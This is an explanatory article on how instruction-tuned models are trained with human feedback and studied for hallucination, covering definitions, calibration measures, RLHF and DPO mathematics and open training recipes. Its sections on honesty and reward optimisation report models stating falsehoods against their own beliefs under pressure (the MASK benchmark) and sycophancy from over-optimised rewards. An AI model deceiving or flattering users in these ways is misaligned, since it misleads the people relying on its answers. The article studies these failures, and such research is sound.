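# Instruction-tuned models trained with human feedback as the subjects of hallucination research

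## What base models, instruction-tuned models and hallucinations are

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In pretraining, the model learns to do this from an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer requests, partly by using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on. These models sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent, assured prose as facts. Researchers call this hallucination and usually study it in instruction-tuned models.

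### Two ways to continue the same text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

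Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A base model is one that has had only this training.

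Lambert gives two models the same opening, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly supplies George W. Bush but then runs on, naming a governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that base model, answers with a full sentence naming Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

Sometimes a base model doesn't answer the question at all. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned version, began to explain that people went to the moon. GPT-3's response was a reasonable prediction, since training text may contain lists of questions,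 as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. The response is also weak evidence about what GPT-3 had learned of the moon landing, because a base model can fail to answer a question and still assign a high probability to the right fact when the text leads up to it.

The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models is less sharp than it was in 2022. Lambert notes that base models have grown more flexible as developers have changed the mixture of training text. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of eight base models on BFCL, a benchmark of whether a model can issue well-formed commands to software tools. Without extra scaffolding, six of them scored zero, but two Qwen3.5 base models produced usable commands. "Base" refers to a stage in the developer's process, so a base model may still have seen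 text that resembles a chat.

### The chat template

When someone types a message to a chatbot, software wraps it in markers before the model processes it. The markers, whose pattern is called the chat template, show where each message begins and ends and give it a role, such as user or assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every stage of post-training relies on this format, so an instruction-tuned model follows it very reliably. Prompting a base model is simpler because the researcher only supplies some text for the model to continue.

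A base model has not been trained with these markers. It also has no special token for the end of its turn, so someone has to decide where its answer ends. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. It is also easy to load the wrong model, because developers label their releases differently. Google adds "-it" to the names of instruction-tuned models and "-pt" to pretrained ones, while Qwen adds "-Base" to base models and no suffix to instruction-tuned ones, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026).

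### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the text the model was given. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. One gave a term from statistics, another an investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained by answering "I don't know" or asking for context.

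That is a hallucination about the world. The other kind concerns a supplied text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of each. In the first, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. In the second, a model summarises an article about a company that missed analysts' revenue forecasts and writes that the company beat them. A grader needs only the article to check the summary, but needs a record of the prizes to check the Nobel answer.

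The two standards can conflict. Suppose a supplied passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues deal with this by requiring a study to specify what counts as the truth, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A claim that the standard can't settle gets the label "unknown" and does not by itself make the output a hallucination. Older summarisation research used a stricter definition, which counted an unsupported claim as a hallucination even if it was true.

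In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead argue for separating hallucination from factual error. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or with the supplied text. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo 2021. By December 2024 that answer was wrong, since Paris had held the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. They argue that the remedies differ, because a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, while an out-of-date model needs new information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows them.

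Their distinction is useful but hard to apply when outsiders can't inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have trained on it. The broader definition, which counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, needs only a reference answer, but the resulting hallucination rate mixes outdated information with invented information.

Papers also differ on what "extrinsic hallucination" means. Liu and colleagues trace one usage to summarisation research, where it means a claim that cannot be verified from the source text. Bang and colleagues use it for a claim inconsistent with the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a claim that contradicts the training data or external reality. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses terms that are easier to tell apart,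 calling conflict with the world a factuality hallucination and conflict with the prompt a faithfulness hallucination.

### True, honest and calibrated answers

An answer is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. A model that represents Murakami as the 2023 laureate and names him gives an honest but false answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a human parallel, a football referee who wrongly assumes that the linesman's reports have nothing to do with whether a player is offside. Because of this mistake, the referee can sincerely make the wrong call.

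Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately. They asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they gave the model a reason to state something else, such as a role in which the truth would be awkward. They scored accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief. Of the 30 models they tested, all current in early 2025, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation probably reflects differences in how companies post-train their models as much as differences in size, and Ren and colleagues interpret it similarly.

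Their method infers a model's beliefs from its answers, so if post-training had also distorted the neutral answers, the comparison would not detect it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes look inside a model to find what it assesses as true. It calls honesty "operationally undefined" when they can't.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain, and a model is well calibrated if about 70% of its answers at 70% confidence are right. The confidence may be a percentage that the model states or a probability computed from its tokens. A well-calibrated model can still give false answers, since about 30% of its answers at 70% confidence are wrong.

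The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard version for neural networks and credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues. The researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

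Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, that bin's gap is 0.3. If it gives ten more at 50% confidence and five are right, that bin's gap is zero, and the ECE over all twenty answers is 0.15.

A model's ECE depends on how its predictions are binned. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives an example of nine predictions with an ECE of 0.104 when sorted into five bins. With ten bins, the ECE rises to about 0.18, if a confidence of exactly 0.7 goes in the lower of its two possible bins. A low ECE is also weak evidence of accuracy. Pavlovic describes a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence, in a set where 70% of the pictures show cats. Its ECE is zero, even though it mislabels the other 30%.

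### What the model computes and what it outputs

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. The list passes through layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates it through arithmetic that mixes in information from earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. They differ with every text, while the model's parameters stay fixed as it runs. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the activations into probabilities for the next token.

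That final calculation reveals only part of what the activations contain. A model has an internal truthfulness signal if its activations differ between true and false statements, or between right and wrong answers, consistently enough for a small classifier called a probe to tell them apart. Kalai and colleagues (2025) treat it as established that activations carry information about factual accuracy.

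Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report an early measurement in instruction-tuned models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They trained a classifier on the final activations of six models from the LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families to predict whether the model had answered correctly. They scored it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six right-wrong pairs, so a detector that orders five pairs correctly scores 5/6, or 0.83.

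The classifier averaged 0.687 over 30 combinations of model and question set, which is clearly better than guessing but too unreliable for vetting answers. It did worse when it was trained on questions from a different set. Semantic entropy, which ignores activations and measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers, reached 0.790. The experiment used only the last activations, so it doesn't show how strong the signal is elsewhere in the model.

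A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. The "cat" classifier has a perfect ECE, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies. A model that gives every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong answer 98% has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, its ECE (with ten equal bins) is 0.485. Training could worsen one measure without changing the other, so a study that reports only one may miss the change.

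A model may output a statement that its activations mark as false, since its output depends on next-token probabilities, and post-training reshapes those to favour answers that people or automatic graders score well. A false answer can also arise without this conflict. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Most likely the model had no correct date to represent. If a misconception is widespread in the training text, the model may instead represent the falsehood as true, and a probe would then agree with the wrong answer. These cases can look identical in the output, but they call for different remedies. Research on falsehoods from instruction-tuned models therefore has to ask what training contributed and what the model still represents correctly.

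## Training an instruction-tuned model with human feedback

Most post-training recipes derive from the one OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe. People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the first model answers new requests, and training raises the probability of the answers that the second model scores highly.

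### Imitating written answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, through Upwork and Scale AI. The labellers wrote the answers they thought the model should give to roughly 13,000 training prompts, most of which also came from labellers. These answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the prompts that labellers had written.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of the base model on these examples. It minimises the total of this loss over all the examples:

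$$-\bigl[\ln \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid x) + \ln \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid x, a_1) + \dots + \ln \pi_\theta(a_n \mid x, a_1 \ldots a_{n-1})\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the written answer. Each $\pi_\theta$ term is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to an answer token given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the answer's tokens. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to the tokens of a two-token answer, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21.

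The loss falls whenever the model comes closer to the written answer, whether or not that answer is true. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a small example from the training of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers noticed that examples mentioning a date cutoff, a by-product of generating the data with other models, were correlated with a tendency to hallucinate such cutoffs. They filtered those examples out of the data for two of the model sizes.

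Loss on held-out examples is also a poor guide to how highly people rate a model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the examples. The held-out loss began to worsen after the first pass, but further passes still improved the labellers' ratings.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, Lambert notes that it is easy to judge which of two poems is better but hard to write a masterpiece. Comparisons between answers let developers train a model on judgements that nobody could write down as a formula.

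OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeller judge each comparison. Where it measured agreement, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

To turn these choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the scores:

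$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.5 higher wins 62% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%.

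The reward model learns to produce such scores. It is a language model whose last layer outputs one number for a prompt and answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Its loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward has no absolute meaning. A score of zero doesn't mark the boundary between true and false, or between acceptable and unacceptable. Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

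"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also tested whether a reward model would generalise to people whose choices it had not trained on. The model predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labellers in its training data and 69.6% of the time for a group left out of it. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the model can't have had much room to improve.

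InstructGPT's reward model learned to score answers from the judgements of labellers whom OpenAI had told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### Raising the reward without drifting too far

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

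$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average reward when prompts $x$ come from a dataset $D$ and answers $y$ come from the model being trained. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the SFT model, which stays fixed. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers from the model being trained, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

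OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a limited update makes the answers that did better than expected more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts, 256,000 sampled answers and a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with a $\beta$ of 2.

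This training made the models worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. A stronger KL penalty did not fix this, even at 100 times the usual $\beta$. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text reversed most of the decline, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to the version trained with that mixture.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

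$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective, which then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

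for each prompt. The policy can change only the second part, and that part is at its best, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose that a model has two possible answers to a question. One is confident and wrong, with a starting probability of 30%, and the other is hedged, with 70%. Raters prefer the confident one in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to 0.5 more reward. With $\beta = 0.25$, the confident answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2$, or about 7.39, relative to the hedged one:

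$$\frac{0.30 \times 7.39}{0.30 \times 7.39 + 0.70} \approx 0.76$$

A fairly mild preference among raters has raised the probability of the wrong answer from 30% to 76%. Raising it to 100% would increase the reward gain over the starting average from 0.23 to 0.35, but it would also increase the penalty from 0.11 to 0.30, so the optimum lies between 30% and 100%.

The result depends strongly on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the confident answer's probability would reach only 41%, and with InstructGPT's value of 0.02 it would be close to 100%. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, because it samples a limited number of answers and each update changes parameters that affect many other answers.

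### How truth enters the objective

The objective does not include whether an answer is true, so truth affects training only to the extent that raters recognise and reward it. The same algorithm would have given different results in the example if the raters' preferences had been different. If they had spotted the error and favoured the hedged answer by the same margin, the wrong answer would have fallen from 30% to about 5%. If they had had no preference, it would have stayed at 30%.

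*Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. For factual questions, the raters' judgement is a proxy for the truth, the reward model is a proxy for the raters' judgement, and a finite training run only approximates the policy that would score highest under the reward model. Errors can enter at any of these steps. For example, a rater may believe a misconception, or the reward model may have learned to give higher scores for a feature that merely accompanies good answers, such as length.

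Optimizing a model harder against an imperfect reward can eventually make it worse. According to Lambert, performance on the real goal usually improves early in training and then declines, even as the measured reward keeps rising. The symptoms Lambert lists include needlessly long answers and sycophancy, in which the model agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. The KL penalty is the main defence, but it limits every departure from the starting model, including useful ones.

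Raters do not necessarily favour confident answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed things that it might depend on. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. InstructGPT also sometimes answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, some of them attributed to "experts", before adding that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers suspect that this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises.

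### What InstructGPT achieved

Labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-sized GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

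The results for truthfulness are more complicated. OpenAI published these figures with its announcement, combining models of different sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The hallucination rate comes from labellers' judgements on tasks with a supplied text, such as summarisation. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions, many of which can lead a model to repeat a common myth. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures. But on the supplied-text tasks it hallucinated more than twice as often as the SFT model, which had only imitated written answers. Ouyang and colleagues give InstructGPT's rate as 21% rather than 17.2%, which would widen that gap.

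The SFT model in the table was trained for 16 passes through the examples, whereas reinforcement learning started from a model trained for two, with some pretraining text mixed in. Because the table doesn't compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, it isn't enough to conclude that reinforcement learning caused the extra hallucinations.

The SFT model may also have made fewer false statements by saying less. Ouyang and colleagues' TruthfulQA results for the 175-billion-parameter models suggest this. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, 51.5% of the SFT model's answers were true, but only 27.1% were both true and informative. For InstructGPT the figures were 71.2% and 68.9%. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 85.2% of the SFT model's answers were true, against 61.0% for InstructGPT, but only 20.6% were both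 true and informative, against 31.5%. Which model ranks as more truthful thus depends on the task, the prompt and the credit given for abstaining.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

PPO is expensive and awkward to run, because developers have to keep several models in memory and generate new answers throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids this by working backwards from the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

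$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Now put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer $y$. The result is a loss that needs only the pairs and two language models:

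$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ln \rho(y_w) - \ln \rho(y_l)]\bigr)$$

In the earlier example, DPO and RLHF favour the same policy. The probability of the confident answer rises from 30% to 76% and that of the hedged answer falls from 70% to 24%, so the logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.93 and −1.07. Their difference is 2, and multiplying by $\beta = 0.25$ gives 0.5, the reward difference that matches a 62% preference. On a large set of comparisons with that split, DPO's average loss is therefore lowest at the policy that RLHF would favour.

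Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. The loss measures only the gap between the two, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable. When a pair has only a single verdict, widening the gap always lowers the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. He thinks reinforcement learning generally gives better final performance but calls the evidence mixed. One difference that matters for hallucination is that DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, so nobody judges the new answers that become likely during training. PPO scores new answers, but with a reward model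 that may be unreliable on them.

### Rewards from programs and judgements from AI

A program can check the answers to some questions. For these, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with the program, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls a "deterministic rule-based verifier". The program might compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run tests on a piece of code, or count the paragraphs in a reply that was supposed to have three. The model receives a fixed reward for each answer that passes.

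This brings correctness directly into the objective, but only for what the program checks. A wrong claim in the explanation of a maths solution is not penalised if the final number is right. Most questions about people, places and events have no comparable checker. If the model is rewarded only for passing the check, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong guess.

Many developers now use a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether researchers can detect what data a model trained on, used groups of eight. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round. Some recipes also drop the KL penalty. Without it, the formula for the optimum no longer applies, and nothing in the objective itself keeps the model's probabilities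 close to the starting model's.

When a program can't check an answer, developers often use another language model as the judge. They give it written criteria and ask which answer is better, then use its choices in place of human comparisons. Lambert credits Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic, with introducing early forms of this, and notes that much of the feedback in what people still call RLHF now comes from AI. The mathematics doesn't change, but whether the feedback favours true answers now depends on what the judge can recognise as true, so a judge that shares a misconception with the model in training won't correct it.

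### The Tülu 3 recipe

Few developers publish enough to show how these methods fit together. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Tülu 3 models, which start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the full training process, and the institute released the data, the code and a checkpoint from each stage.

SFT used 939,344 prompts, more than 70 times as many as InstructGPT. Over a third concerned mathematics, and another 100,000 came from real conversations between users and GPT-4. The team generally kept existing answers written by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to supply missing answers and replace those from weaker models. Much of this stage therefore trained the model to imitate another instruction-tuned model, including any mistakes it made.

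Next, the team collected answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model and other models, and built 354,192 preference pairs from comparisons between these answers. They trained on the pairs with a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the answer, so that long answers don't dominate. Finally, they trained the model with RLVR on maths problems and instructions with checkable constraints.

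Scores after each stage show what changed:

| Model and stage | TruthfulQA | PopQA | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, SFT | 46.8 | 29.3 | 76.2 | 12.4 |
| 8B, DPO | 56.1 | 29.3 | 84.3 | 33.5 |
| 8B, RLVR | 55.0 | 29.1 | 87.6 | 34.5 |
| 70B, SFT | 55.7 | 48.6 | 91.1 | 26.3 |
| 70B, DPO | 67.9 | 46.3 | 93.5 | 49.6 |
| 70B, RLVR | 67.6 | 46.5 | 93.5 | 49.8 |

PopQA contains factual questions about particular people, works and places, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. The TruthfulQA scores here are from a multiple-choice version, so they aren't comparable with InstructGPT's.

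DPO produced a large gain on TruthfulQA and an even larger one in the AI judge's preferences, while recall of facts on PopQA stayed flat or fell slightly. RLVR barely changed the scores on either factual test. Most likely, preference training changed which answers the models tended to give without adding much knowledge. The small fall on PopQA at 70B is weak evidence of a real decline, since changing only the random seed for SFT moved that model's average over all tests between 70.0 and 72.6. TruthfulQA scores also dropped as the team added more SFT data, even though average performance improved.

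This pattern fits what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, in which the base model already has most of the knowledge and post-training draws it out. The small scale of early post-training fits the theory too. According to OpenAI, InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. The theory is harder to apply to recent models with much longer reinforcement learning. A run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 processors, and Lambert leaves open whether training on that scale only elicits abilities or also teaches new ones.

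### What "Instruct" covers in 2025 and 2026

For InstructGPT, people wrote the example answers and ranked the outputs. The word "Instruct" in a model's name no longer implies that people did either. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three lines of models trained from one base model. "Think" models write out their reasoning before answering, "Instruct" models answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models are trained with reinforcement learning without SFT first.

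According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct line's SFT stage starts from the Think line's SFT model rather than from the base model. It trains on about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed, some of them with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The next stage is DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. A GPT model judged some of the pairs. Others come from Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, so no one has to compare them. The developers also adjusted answer lengths in the pairs to encourage concise replies. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

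Comparing the Olmo 3 base model with its Instruct SFT checkpoint measures the effect of two rounds of SFT, one of which taught the model to reason at length. The order of stages also varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model trained with reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a further alignment stage. An "RL checkpoint" from Apertus has therefore had no DPO, unlike one from OLMo 2.

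SFT and preference training are not always distinct, because a model can learn to produce the answers a reward model favors through SFT's imitation loss. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers to a prompt, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and use them as SFT examples. Lambert notes that Llama 2 and DeepSeek R1 both went through such a stage.

People still shape these models by choosing the prompts, writing the criteria for AI judges, and supplying some of the answers and comparisons. The judges have usually been trained on human preferences too. But outsiders can tell how much each source contributed only when a developer publishes the data, and Lambert and colleagues found that, as of November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had public post-training data.

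## Choosing which model to test and how to question it

Most research on hallucination uses instruction-tuned models, largely for practical reasons. These are the models people use, so their false answers can mislead people. They reply to a plainly worded question and then stop, which lets an automatic grader compare the reply with a reference answer. They can also abstain in words that a grader recognises. Developers publish the weights of many of them, which researchers need to read activations. Base models often have published weights too, but mostly lack the other advantages. Still, a researcher who tests only an instruction-tuned model can't tell which of its behaviours came from post-training.

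### Which models researchers have tested

Farquhar and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For longer answers they used GPT-4, whose token probabilities and activations outsiders could not access at the time. They therefore had to use a simpler version of semantic entropy and leave out the classifier trained on activations.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in base and instruct versions, but its main results table covers only the instruct versions. *HalluScan* (2026) presents a benchmark specifically for instruction-following models. Among broader surveys, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 base models and 9 tuned ones on 15 tasks, and *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues,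 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families.

Base models were more common in early probing research. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, for example, used base versions of Llama 2 in their 2023 work on true and false statements. Base models suit this work because the researcher supplies the statements and the model only has to process them. Readers sometimes have to look beyond a paper's abstract to find out whether it tested a base or chat model. The abstract of *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) mentions only "the LLaMA family", which includes both.

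### What each choice of model can show

Testing only an instruction-tuned model shows how often it hallucinates under the chosen conditions and whether a detector catches its errors. That may be all a company needs when deciding whether to deploy the model, but the test gives no evidence on whether post-training made hallucination more or less common.

Testing a base model shows what pretraining alone can produce. If a base model states a falsehood, or its activations separate true statements from false ones, post-training isn't necessary for that result. A later section covers a proof that base models must make some errors. But a result from a base model may not hold for the chatbot that developers make from it.

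A matched pair of base and tuned models allows a direct comparison because the two share their pretraining and answer the same questions. When Hong and colleagues grouped their models by scores across all the tasks, the groups followed model family more closely than they followed the split between base and tuned. Comparing a Llama chat model with a Mistral base model would therefore mostly measure the difference between Llama and Mistral.

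Staged checkpoints can show at which training stage a change occurred. For example, the scores for Tülu 3 8B show that its gain on TruthfulQA came at the DPO stage, whereas a matched pair would have shown only the total change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares checkpoints after SFT, after preference training and at final release for four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). This is the most informative of the four designs, but few developers release the checkpoints. Each stage also combines an algorithm with a particular dataset and starts from the previous stage's output. Moon calls the comparisons between stages observational and notes that OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share nearly the same recipe, so the four models provide fewer than four independent tests.

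### Why a released pair can't isolate the effect of RLHF

A base model and its released instruct version usually differ in SFT, preference training, safety data and formatting, so researchers can't attribute a difference in their behavior to RLHF alone.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, state this limit for their own comparison. They gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1, at 70 and 405 billion parameters, the first 60 steps of a simulated epidemic in its growth phase. Each model had to continue the series for 210 steps, during which an intervention reversed the growth. The researchers scored the whole spread of each model's forecasts, so a model's error increased if the high end of its spread was far above the outcome. The instruct model's error was at least ten times the base model's on 41% of the series at 70 billion parameters and on 63% at 405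 billion. In a control with linear growth, the instruct model's error never reached ten times the base model's at either size.

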